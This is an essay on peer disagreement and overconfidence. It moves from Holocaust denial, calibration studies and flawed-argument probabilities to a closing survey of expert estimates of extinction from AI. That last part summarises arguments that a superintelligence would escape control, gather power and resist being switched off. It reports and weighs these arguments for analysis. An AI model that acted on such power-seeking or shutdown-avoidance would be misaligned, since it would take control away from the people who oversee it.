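You can usually find better grounds in the way deniers argue. The historian Deborah Lipstadt (2018), in *Holocaust Denial*, discusses their demand for the one document that would prove the Holocaust happened. You can see that this is a bad way to do history without having read any of the documents, because historians establish large events, such as the First World War, from many records that support one another. Another denier, David Irving, sued Lipstadt for libel because she had called him a denier and a distorter of historical evidence. As Stanley Fish recounts in *Holocaust Denial and Academic Freedom*, a London judge ruled in her favour in April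 2000. You can check whether a writer has misquoted a document by comparing the quotation with the original, without first deciding whether the Holocaust happened.

The argument about two friends who both carefully checked their sums also applies here, because your belief is based on a huge number of separate sources. If someone who has studied those sources denies the belief, something has probably gone badly wrong with one of you, and you know more about your own honesty and state of mind than about theirs.

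To make the case harder, suppose the denier is a trained historian who has written careful books about medieval trade, quotes accurately and has no known prejudice. His record is still a poor guide to his reliability when he denies something that practically all his colleagues accept, just as your friend's record on ordinary bills is a poor guide when she says $450. Even before studying the Holocaust yourself, you could have said that such a denial would make you suspect a hidden prejudice or a breakdown.

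To remove this ground too, you would have to imagine that half of all careful historians had read the same archives and denied the Holocaust. In that world, someone who had gone through the archives alone would have reason to wonder whether she had misunderstood them. Kelly might still say that she should go by the documents. But it would be very strange for half of the experts to get such clear evidence wrong, and rereading the documents wouldn't be enough to explain why they had. In the actual world, Independence doesn't protect the denier, because it rules out only the short argument that the Holocaust happened and so anyone who denies it must be a bad judge of whether it did.

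### What separates this from dogmatism

Your reasons for distrusting the denier would also apply to someone on your own side. If a historian misquoted documents in support of a true claim, you should trust him less. A dogmatist who dismisses everyone who disagrees with him has no such standard, because the only fault he finds in them is their disagreement. Ann does somewhat better, because if she distrusts Beth for her views about souls, she also has to distrust an ally who supports abortion rights but shares those views.

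But Ann's list of Beth's mistakes is weaker evidence than it looks. Christensen describes a case in which repeated disagreement does justify distrust. You know that your almanac comes from a good publisher and is right 98 percent of the time. Of everyone else's almanacs, 99 percent are just as good, but 1 percent come from a publisher called Acme and are right only 1 percent of the time. You and a stranger each look up the answers to some unrelated yes-or-no questions. If the almanacs' mistakes are unrelated, a single disagreement should leave you about 60 percent confident in your almanac's answer. If the almanacs also disagree on the second question, you should be about 93 percent confident in each of your answers, and after a third disagreement, 99.7 percent.

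You had to know that your almanac wasn't an Acme and that the three questions were unrelated, but you didn't have to assume that it was right about any of them. Ann doesn't have comparable evidence that her moral outlook came from a better source than Beth's. And if they disagree about souls, infants and abortion because they disagree about God, the three disputes provide little more evidence than one would.

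Elga also lets you discount your own earlier opinions after a fundamental change of view, such as a religious conversion or a quick loss of faith. If a preacher converts a man over the weekend, on Monday he may discount the doubts he had about preachers on Friday, just as on Friday he could have discounted the opinions he would hold on Monday. Neither version of him seems well placed to judge, and he would do better to find out how many such conversions last.

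Ann can also find independent reasons to doubt herself before she settles what she thinks of Beth. Christensen's example is Isaac, who thinks his country's president is a habitual liar. Isaac loathes the man so much that hearing him on the radio turns Isaac's stomach. He knows that this loathing may distort his judgement of the president's honesty and of the people who defend the president. Christensen thinks Isaac should be less confident, but he isn't sure how to work out how much less, since Isaac's estimate of his own bias may be biased too. If Ann feels as strongly about abortion, she should be suspicious of how easily she found Beth unreliable.

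Some people worry that Elga's view tells you to listen only to those who agree with you. He answers that you should still consider opposing arguments with an open mind, and that his view only concerns how much disagreement itself should change your confidence. He adds that people who share an outlook don't agree about everything, so you will often have to become less confident when your allies disagree with you. This is reasonable, but it won't make someone whose friends all think alike any less confident.

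### Large gaps and deep disagreements

A Holocaust denier who misquotes documents at least accepts that documents are evidence. According to *Historiographic Revision and Revisionism*, when historians use evidence and their standard methods to prove that the Holocaust happened, deniers fall back on disputing the standards. The dispute about what happened then becomes what philosophers call a deep disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes these as disagreements about fundamental principles, worldviews or perspectives, in which the two sides have nothing more basic to appeal to.

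In a survey also called *Disagreement*, Peter Brössel and Anna-Maria Asunta Eder give the example of Marco and Marie. Marco grew up in a fundamentalist Christian community and believes, on the authority of the Bible, that the Earth is around 10,000 years old. Marie accepts evolution and thinks the Earth is millions of years old. Whatever argument one gives, the other rejects at least one of its premises. They can't even agree on what counts as evidence, since an experience that one regards as a revelation may be a hallucination to the other.

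A disagreement can be extreme without being deep. When you say $43 and your friend says $450, her answer is absurd, but the waiter could settle the matter in seconds. A disagreement can also be deep without being extreme. Suppose Marco uses the Bible to date the Babylonian destruction of Jerusalem, Marie uses Babylonian records, and their dates are a year apart. Neither date is absurd, but Marco and Marie may never agree on how to decide between them.

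Their dispute about the age of the Earth is extreme and deep. Each may find the other's answer insane, like the two diners who scoffed at each other's shares, but they have no history of settled disputes from which to tell whose reaction is more reliable. This makes it harder for Marie to dismiss Marco's answer the way you dismiss your friend's answer of $450. Your friend also accepts that a share can't be larger than the bill, and would probably withdraw her answer once she saw the total. Marie can point to the radioactive dating of rocks, but Marco rejects it.

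Marie can still use whatever Marco accepts. Christensen suggests that you may only have to set aside the parts of your reasoning that the other person disputes. If your friend agrees that each share of the bill is $42.87 before rounding up to the next dollar, but still insists on $45, you can use the $42.87 to judge her answer. Similarly, if Marco trusts a hospital to know how quickly a radioactive tracer decays, Marie can ask him why the same physics should fail for rocks.

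## How often people who feel certain are wrong

When you dismiss your friend's answer of $450, you rely on a comparison that people rarely get wrong, so near-certainty is justified in the bill cases. But all you can observe in yourself is that you feel certain, and since the 1970s psychologists have tested how often people who feel certain are right.

In *Knowing with Certainty*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) had people choose answers to general-knowledge questions and state how sure they were of each one. About 20 percent of the answers that people called completely certain were wrong. In another experiment, 66 people judged which cause of death in each of 106 pairs killed more people, and gave the odds that they were right. They could give odds as high as they liked, even above a million to one.

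| Odds people gave | Share correct if the odds were accurate | Share actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.9999% | 90% |

People who gave odds of a million to one that they were right should have given odds of 9 to 1. They were right more often when they gave higher odds, and their odds were fairly accurate up to about 3 to 1. But extreme odds were common, with about half of the nearly 7,000 judgements made at odds above 50 to 1.

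Misunderstanding odds doesn't seem to explain the overconfidence, because later participants were still overconfident after the researchers explained odds more fully. The researchers also offered a bet. For every answer a participant had given odds of 50 to 1 or more, the experimenter would draw a chip from a bag of 100 white chips and 2 red ones. The participant would pay a dollar for each wrong answer and collect a dollar for each red chip. Anyone whose odds were accurate would at least break even on average. Most people agreed to play, although about one in eight of these answers was wrong. On 100 such answers, they would pay about $12.50 and collect about $2.

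You can't assume that the 10 percent error rate also holds for restaurant bills. Murders make the news and strokes seldom do, so a question about which kills more people can mislead nearly everyone in the same direction. Nothing similar misleads people about 2 + 2. There is also some evidence that overconfidence depends on difficulty. *Individual differences in overconfidence* describes a tendency for people to overestimate how well they have done on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. Other psychologists have found that this pattern nearly disappears once they correct for problems of method. For example, researchers often call a question hard because many people got it wrong, which builds some overconfidence into the hard group. Even if these psychologists are right, nobody has shown that people are wrong about very simple sums nearly as often as they are about causes of death.

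The result matters more for Lackey's argument, which requires justified confidence, not just the feeling of it. In the earlier table of dinners, knowing that you weren't joking justified 91 percent confidence when honest mistakes were as rare as one in a million. If you and your friend each make honest mistakes in one answer out of ten, as people did when they gave their highest odds, the same knowledge justifies just over 50 percent, even though you would feel equally sure.

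### Officials, pundits and rain forecasters

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, reports a much larger test of people whose work depends on judging uncertainty. Between 2015 and 2023, 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they put the chance at 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than 25 percent of the time. Of the statements they put at 90 percent, 57 percent were true. Some answered in words instead of numbers, and 32 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

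The officials' expertise seems to have helped very little. When they said they were 95 percent sure, they were right 62 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for members of the public who took one of the same surveys online. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament about world politics, were right 85 percent of the time, though on different questions. Even 85 percent is odds of less than 6 to 1, while 95 percent is odds of 19 to 1.

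The officials were answering quickly and from memory, and Friedman treats the results as a measure of intuition rather than considered analysis. He also cites a study in which 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts turned out to be underconfident. So it would be a mistake to assume that a careful professional who claims 95 percent certainty is right only 62 percent of the time. But the officials did even worse on questions about the future than on questions about the present, although the two sets may not have been equally difficult.

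Friedman found that the officials erred more when they thought a statement was true than when they thought it was false. Statements they called a "remote chance" were true 12 percent of the time, while those they called "almost certain" were false much more often. To check that his choice of statements hadn't caused this, he asked some officials for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such pairs, the two average answers added up to 110 percent. People seem to find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. Someone who is sure that a thing will happen therefore has a little more reason for self-doubt than someone equally sure that it won't, at least if both were asked for the chance that it will.

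The best-known results on experts come from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected 82,361 predictions by 284 specialists in politics, economics and journalism. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, his later book with Dan Gardner, about 27 percent of the events they considered sure things didn't happen, and about 15 percent of those they gave little or no chance did. *Long range subjective probability*, which scores some of the longest-range forecasts from the same project, warns that reviewers have often exaggerated how badly the experts did. Still, 27 percent is close to what Friedman found. People are also overconfident when they estimate quantities. Soll, Palley and colleagues note in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that when people give a range they are 90 percent sure contains the true figure, the figure falls within that range as little as half the time.

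Some people's confidence is justified. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* contrasts Tetlock's experts with weather forecasters. When the forecasters give a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains 70 percent of the time. They learn the next day whether it rained, and then make the same kind of judgement again. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* reports that a lot of practice with prompt, clear feedback reduces overconfidence, but that people seldom get such practice in life. Disputes over restaurant bills do provide it, because a calculator settles each one. The friends in Elga's example had settled a hundred disputes this way, so they were in the same position as the forecasters.

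*Judgments About the Relevance of Evidence in the Context of Peer Disagreements* (Konigsberg, 2014) explains why people who know these figures may not apply them to themselves. Suppose you find a candlestick in the hall and conclude that Colonel Mustard is the murderer. You have been wrong 70 percent of the time when you inferred the culprit from the weapon and the room. You should take that record into account, but you only look for such a check when you feel unsure. If the candlestick seems conclusive, the record seems to concern other, less obvious cases, so you don't use it to correct your confidence.

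This describes the stubborn diner well, and it would explain why people accepted the bet with the poker chips. Yet one of Friedman's experiments suggests that a warning can reduce overconfidence. Before they started, he told a random group of officials that earlier participants had been badly overconfident. They spent an average of two minutes reading this, and their estimates averaged 23 points away from 50 percent rather than 28. Their accuracy also improved. Friedman measured it by the squared distance between each estimate and the truth, so lower scores are better, and the average fell from 0.291 to 0.274. But even with the warning, the average official did worse than someone who answered 50 percent to every question, who would have scored 0.25.

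### Your own certainty and the other person's competence

Elga lets you count finding a peer's answer insane as evidence that the peer is wrong. But if that reaction comes largely from certainty about your own answer, it can't add much support to that certainty.

Oktar, Byers and Lombrozo, in *Disagreement Judgments Capture More than Differences in Beliefs*, tested what makes people feel that someone disagrees with them. They asked 238 adults in the United States to rate three statements about science, religion, politics or morality from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Each participant then saw ratings from twelve other people, all invented by the researchers. These ratings covered the whole scale. Participants rated how much they disagreed with each person and how biased, warm and competent they thought that person was.

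Participants felt more disagreement the further apart two ratings were, but the researchers could predict their answers considerably better if they also knew how extreme the participant's own rating was, meaning how far it lay from 50. People with extreme views tended to give judgements of disagreement nearer the ends of the scale. Suppose you rate a statement 95 and meet someone who rates it 40, while your neighbour rates it 75 and meets someone who rates it 20. Both gaps are 55 points, but you are more likely than your neighbour to report total disagreement. The extremity of participants' own views also helped to predict how biased, cold or incompetent they thought the other person was.

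Oktar and colleagues tested one innocent explanation, that people think in odds. They measured distance in a way that allows for this, and it predicted people's answers much less well than extremity did. The adjustment matters because equal distances on a percentage scale can hide very unequal differences of opinion. Going from 50 to 75 percent moves the odds from even to 3 to 1, whereas going from 75 to 99 percent moves them from 3 to 1 to 99 to 1.

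When an opponent strikes you as incompetent, part of the reason may be your own certainty, so her apparent incompetence shouldn't count as further evidence, beyond your confidence, that she is wrong. People at opposite ends of a dispute could both react to each other this way, and they would do so more strongly than people in the middle.

The study doesn't show that such reactions are mistaken. The other people were invented, so the researchers couldn't compare participants' judgements of competence with how competent those people really were. They also didn't ask whether an answer was insane. For competence and warmth, they asked how the person would look to others who shared the participant's view, which is an indirect way of finding out what the participant thinks. And because participants brought their own opinions, those with extreme views may have differed from the others in ways besides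 their certainty, such as how much they knew.

There may even be good reasons for the pattern. Oktar and colleagues suggest that an extreme view on one question, such as vaccination, can be a sign that two people will disagree about many related questions. At the restaurant, you are certain and suspicious of your friend because you compared $450 with the total. Without a comparison like that, finding your opponent strange can't show that your certainty is justified.

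### An argument that may contain a mistake

Most of the people in these studies were giving quick impressions. Someone who has spent years on an argument might reasonably say that her confidence comes from the argument and that the results don't apply to her. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why an argument doesn't fully protect her. They were writing about reports on unlikely catastrophes, such as the destruction of the Earth by a particle collider. If a report concludes that the chance is one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. To get the chance you should actually believe, you have to allow for the possibility that it isn't:

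P(X) = P(X given sound) × P(sound) + P(X given flawed) × P(flawed)

X is the catastrophe. The first term of the sum is the report's own figure, reduced slightly because the argument may be flawed. The report leaves out the second term, which is the chance of a flaw multiplied by the probability you would give the catastrophe if you learned that the argument was flawed. In the paper's example, both of these are one in a thousand, so the second term is one in a million. That makes the catastrophe about a thousand times as likely as the report concludes. If it happened, the most likely explanation by far would be that the report had made a mistake.

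The formula also works for arguments that something is almost sure to happen. Suppose one argument puts the chance of an event at 0.01 percent and another puts it at 99 percent, about as far apart as the estimates of human extinction from AI. Suppose also that each argument has a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw, and that you would give the event a 10 percent chance without the argument. For the first argument, the chance of the event is then 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or about 0.51 percent. For the second, it is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05, or about 94.6 percent. The table shows the results for other chances of a flaw and the same 10 percent fallback.

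| Chance that the argument is flawed | An argument for 0.01% supports | An argument for 99% supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02% | 98.9% |
| 1% | 0.11% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 0.51% | 94.6% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 81.2% |

If the argument has a 5 percent chance of being flawed, the low figure becomes about 51 times as large. The high figure falls only from 99 percent to about 94.5 percent, but the chance that the event won't happen rises from 1 percent to about 5.5 percent, and the odds drop from 99 to 1 to about 17 to 1. With this fallback, no argument of that quality could justify a probability below 0.5 percent or above 95.5 percent, even one that concluded the event was impossible or certain.

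Allowing for mistakes in this way still leaves the two people far apart, one at 0.51 percent and the other at 94.6 percent. It gives each of them a reason to be somewhat less certain, but they would have that reason even if they had never met. To move further, each would need a reason to think that the chance of a flaw is much higher than 5 percent, and the other person's disagreement might be one.

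The result depends heavily on the fallback, which Ord and colleagues consider the hardest part to estimate. If the person at 99 percent would still say 80 percent without her main argument, because she has other reasons, she need only come down to 98 percent. If the person at 0.01 percent has a fallback of 0.1 percent, he can stay below 0.02 percent. Both may be tempted to choose a fallback near their original answer, and it is hard to say what would be wrong with that without discussing all their other reasons. But the formula does rule out going straight from "my argument gives 0.01 percent" to "the chance is 0.01 percent".

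Ord and colleagues accept that their own reasoning could be wrong too, but even a small chance that they are right greatly raises the estimated risk. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that their method is mistaken and you should have accepted the report's figure of one in a billion. The remaining 10 percent chance that they are right still brings the probability to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 1 in 10⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to support that number, however safe the collider is.

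### One sum or thirty steps

The same correction makes almost no difference to restaurant bills. Suppose your comparison of $450 with the total goes wrong once in 10,000 times, as in the earlier example. Even if it has gone wrong, the share probably isn't $450, since dinners seldom cost that much, so you might use a fallback probability of one in 100. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the chance that your friend is right. You can remove most of that possibility by looking at the bill again.

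A single unchecked sum is less reliable. Ord and colleagues cite figures showing that hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on it. They also guess that people who write risk assessments make a mistake in about one in 1,000 simple calculations. That error rate is low enough for splitting a bill, but it is far higher than one in a million. You can be more confident in a sum if you can repeat it by other methods, as the diner did with his pencil and calculator, or if other people have done it countless times, as they have with 2 + 2.

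An argument with more steps is more likely to contain a mistake. Before the opening of another collider, at Brookhaven in New York, physicists estimated that the chance of its producing a dangerous form of matter was less than two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the risk they had calculated. If the chance of an error per step was 1 in 1,000, the total rises to 3 percent, and at 1 in 100 it rises to 26 percent.

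This argument did contain a flaw. The physicists had reasoned partly from the fact that natural collisions in space haven't destroyed the Earth. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody could have observed anything else, because no one would be left on a destroyed planet. They corrected for this and arrived at an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, so the formula needs a fallback instead of counting every flaw as a disaster.

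Rechecking a calculation can miss mistakes in the theory or model behind it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left one form of lithium out of their model. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay was heating it. Another physicist who repeated his calculation would have got the same answer and become more confident in it. Splitting a restaurant bill leaves little room for such mistakes, since it takes only arithmetic and the assumption that everyone pays the same.

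A correction for overconfidence shouldn't count the same doubt twice. If someone reached 99 percent by giving each premise a probability and multiplying, her figure already includes her doubts about those premises. The correction is for errors her figure doesn't reflect, such as a premise she didn't notice she was using or probabilities that were too high. The studies of overconfidence suggest that people often set probabilities too high. Multiplying ten premises that each seem 99 percent likely gives a conclusion that is about 90 percent likely, but if each premise is really only 90 percent likely, the result is about 35 percent.

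Several arguments for the same conclusion can make it more secure, provided they don't fail together. The later safety report on the Large Hadron Collider argued that black holes would evaporate, that if they didn't they would keep an electric charge, and that even if both claims were wrong, the survival of dense stars showed that black holes couldn't quickly consume the Earth. If two independent arguments each have a 5 percent chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25 percent. Suppose the probability of disaster is 0.01 percent if either argument is sound and 10 percent if both are flawed. The overall probability is then about 0.035 percent, compared with 0.51 percent when there is only one argument. But if both arguments rely on the same unnoticed assumption, the second adds much less protection.

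## Estimates of extinction from AI, from near zero to 99 percent

The figures of 0.01 and 99 percent in the example of the two flawed arguments are close to estimates people have given in the dispute about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a 2024 post in which Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 percent, and a 2023 post in which Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, put it below 1 percent. LeCun has said elsewhere that it is less likely than extinction by an asteroid, which would put it well under 0.01 percent this century.

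Eliezer Yudkowsky has been writing about the dangers of AI since 2001. People usually place him next to Yampolskiy, but his central claim is a conditional prediction rather than a percentage. In a 2025 book, he and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence using anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. They give no date.

Two other pioneers of neural networks gave estimates in between. Geoffrey Hinton said on BBC radio in December 2024 that there was a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades. Earlier that year, he had said that his own estimate was above 50 percent, but that he gave the lower figure to allow for people who thought the risk was smaller, which is a conciliationist's reason. Yoshua Bengio told Australia's ABC in 2023 that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome, which needn't mean extinction, at about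 20 percent.

### Why each side is so sure

Yampolskiy argues that nobody can indefinitely control a system far more intelligent than its controllers. Ordinary software can be repaired after it fails, but a superintelligence would have to avoid every fatal mistake for as long as it existed, even while changing itself. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training doesn't let engineers choose precisely what goals a modern AI system ends up with. According to a hypothesis called instrumental convergence, systems with very different goals would have reason to gather power and avoid being switched off, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference. A system much more capable than humans would succeed, and humans would have no second attempt. Competition between companies makes it likely that someone will build such a system anyway.

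LeCun argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. In his view, humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals, and engineers can give machines other objectives and build in limits. He expects AI to improve gradually, so that its makers can find and fix faults while it is still weak, as engineers did with jet engines. He also thinks today's language models lack much of what human-level intelligence requires. Other sceptics add that killing everyone would be extremely hard because people live in so many places, and that governments would respond to smaller disasters first. They also distrust long theoretical arguments about machines that nobody has built.

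Sceptics about extinction from AI multiply the probabilities of the things extinction would require, while people worried about it multiply the probabilities of the things survival would require. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, a participant worried about AI summed up the sceptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive" and her own as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". A conjunctive outcome needs several things to happen together. If extinction requires four things, each with a 30 percent chance, the chance of extinction is about 0.8 percent. If survival requires four such things, the chance of survival is about 0.8 percent and the chance of extinction is about 99.2 percent.

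Either calculation could mislead, because the steps aren't independent. An AI clever enough to escape control is also more likely to defeat whatever people try next. If the first of four steps towards extinction has a 30 percent chance, and each later step has a 60 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is 6.5 percent instead of 0.8 percent. The same correction applies to survival, since a world that slows AI development probably also has more time to make AI safe. To justify an extreme figure by listing many steps, either side has to show that the later steps remain unlikely even after the earlier ones have happened.

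### What the numbers are about

Some of the gap comes from people answering different questions. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count a threat as existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Besides extinction, that covers AI permanently taking power from humans, or a totalitarian government that nobody can ever remove. Rosenberg and colleagues used a much narrower definition, under which the catastrophe had to begin before 2100 and either kill everyone or, for at least a million years, keep the world's population below a million or its yearly output below $1 trillion. If AI ruled over eight billion comfortable humans forever, that would be an existential catastrophe for Grey and Segerie but not for Rosenberg and colleagues.

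Estimates also depend on the period they cover. If AI had a steady 1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, the total risk would be 26 percent over 30 years, 53 percent over 75 years, and 99 percent over about 460 years. Two people who agreed about the yearly risk could therefore give estimates as different as Hinton's and Yampolskiy's if they were estimating over different periods. Field doesn't give a period for either Yampolskiy's estimate or LeCun's.

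Yudkowsky and Soares also make their claim conditional on someone building a superintelligence. If you were 95 percent sure that a superintelligence would kill everyone, but thought there was only a 40 percent chance of anyone building one this century, you would put the chance of extinction from AI this century at 38 percent, leaving aside other kinds of AI.

These differences can't account for most of the gap between the extremes. Suppose someone gives extinction from AI this century a 0.01 percent chance, and thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that anyone will build a superintelligence. Even if all of the danger comes from superintelligence, she gives extinction only a 0.1 percent chance given that someone builds one. If she also thinks permanent loss of power is nine times as likely as extinction, she gives one or the other a 1 percent chance. Compared with someone at 99 percent,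 the ratio of their odds has fallen from nearly a million to nearly 10,000, but the gap between their estimates has only fallen from about 99 percentage points to 98.

### The forecasting tournament

A better way to compare people's estimates is to ask everyone the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants included experts on AI and other dangers, and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting near-term events in forecasting tournaments. The organisers rewarded participants for persuading one another as well as for accuracy. They counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left alive.

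The median superforecaster gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.38 percent chance, and the median AI expert gave it 3 percent. For a catastrophe, defined as AI killing more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 2.13 percent for superforecasters and 12 percent for AI experts. Neither group persuaded the other much.

| Extinction from AI by | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert | Expert figure as a multiple |
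|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The multiple falls as the period gets longer, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about when the danger will arrive. When the organisers later asked superforecasters to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across most tasks, would exist by 2070, their median rose only to 1 percent. Doubts that advanced AI was coming therefore don't fully explain their low answers.

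Estimates differed much more within each group than the medians did between groups. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered the question about 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Most of the 29 AI experts answered between one in a thousand and near certainty. A superforecaster who answers one in a million and another who answers one in a trillion both sound sure that AI won't cause extinction, but the second estimate is a million times lower.

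Nobody's record can justify such fine distinctions, because you would need to check millions of someone's one-in-a-million forecasts to test whether they are accurate. A question's wording can also change answers at this end of the scale enormously. When the organisers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, the median answer was 5 percent, but it fell to one in 30 million when they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. Superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, but an answer of one in a billion from anyone probably means little more than "extremely unlikely".

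The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 other questions from the tournament that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them. Among the experts, those with more accurate short-term forecasts didn't give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-term risk. Superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected 2030, but systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. The experts were closer, but one question about mathematics doesn't show which group is right about extinction.

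Intermediate estimates are common among people who build AI. Field cites a survey of thousands of researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, in which roughly 40 percent put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI progress above 10 percent. Anyone who says 99 percent or one in a million disagrees with most of these researchers too.

### Whether the sceptics know the arguments

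Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the case for worrying about AI. Field's survey gives some support to a similar suspicion about AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that supported the study. Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

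Their answers tended to fall into two clusters, which Field calls the views of AI as a controllable tool and as an uncontrollable agent. People who held the first view tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. They also wanted to build advanced AI sooner. People who held the second view tended to agree that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

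The clusters describe tendencies and don't sort everyone into one camp or the other. Of all respondents, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least one in five agreed with both. These views are consistent, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. The survey measured agreement with statements, not probabilities, so it doesn't show how likely either cluster thinks extinction is.

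People in the tool cluster tended to know less about AI safety. All respondents knew at least a little about machine-learning algorithms, but 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly says that only 21 percent had heard of it.) Among people who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that become more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent thought you can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

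Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. The 15 percent who trusted the off switch despite knowing about scalable oversight were probably about four people.

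Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that ignorance causes low concern. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety than people who think the danger is a fantasy. Safety researchers are both familiar with the concepts and worried, so including them strengthens the correlation. People already interested in the subject may also have been more willing to answer the email. A sceptic could also point out that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less than others about ordinary machine learning. Knowing the name for an idea may not matter much either, since 51 percent agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts.

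Field did include an experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Agreement with the nine statements shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. A few minutes of reading is also a weak test of the effect of familiarity.

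### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Rosenberg and colleagues had run a much longer test in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. They chose eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The eleven members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, whom the organisers expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended many of them.

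Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive for humanity, and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Participants argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls, the two summarised each other's views and then looked for events that would change their minds.

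By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments much as the other group would have put them. The sceptics could explain instrumental convergence, the speed of recent progress and the commercial pressure to be careless. The concerned group could explain how many things would have to go wrong, how hard it is to kill everyone, and how little direct evidence there was. The estimates barely moved:

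| | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the other group's arguments don't seem to have been the main reason. Three said that since the release of GPT-4, politicians and the public had taken AI more seriously than they had expected. A fourth now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing what the study defined as a catastrophe. A fifth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one only corrected a typing error.

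This is fairly good evidence that the sceptics' low estimates didn't come from unfamiliarity with the case for concern. It isn't conclusive, because people can summarise an argument without fully understanding it, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. The organisers had also picked people who disagreed strongly, and most of the sceptics had already spent months in the tournament without changing their minds. People with weaker opinions might have changed their estimates more.

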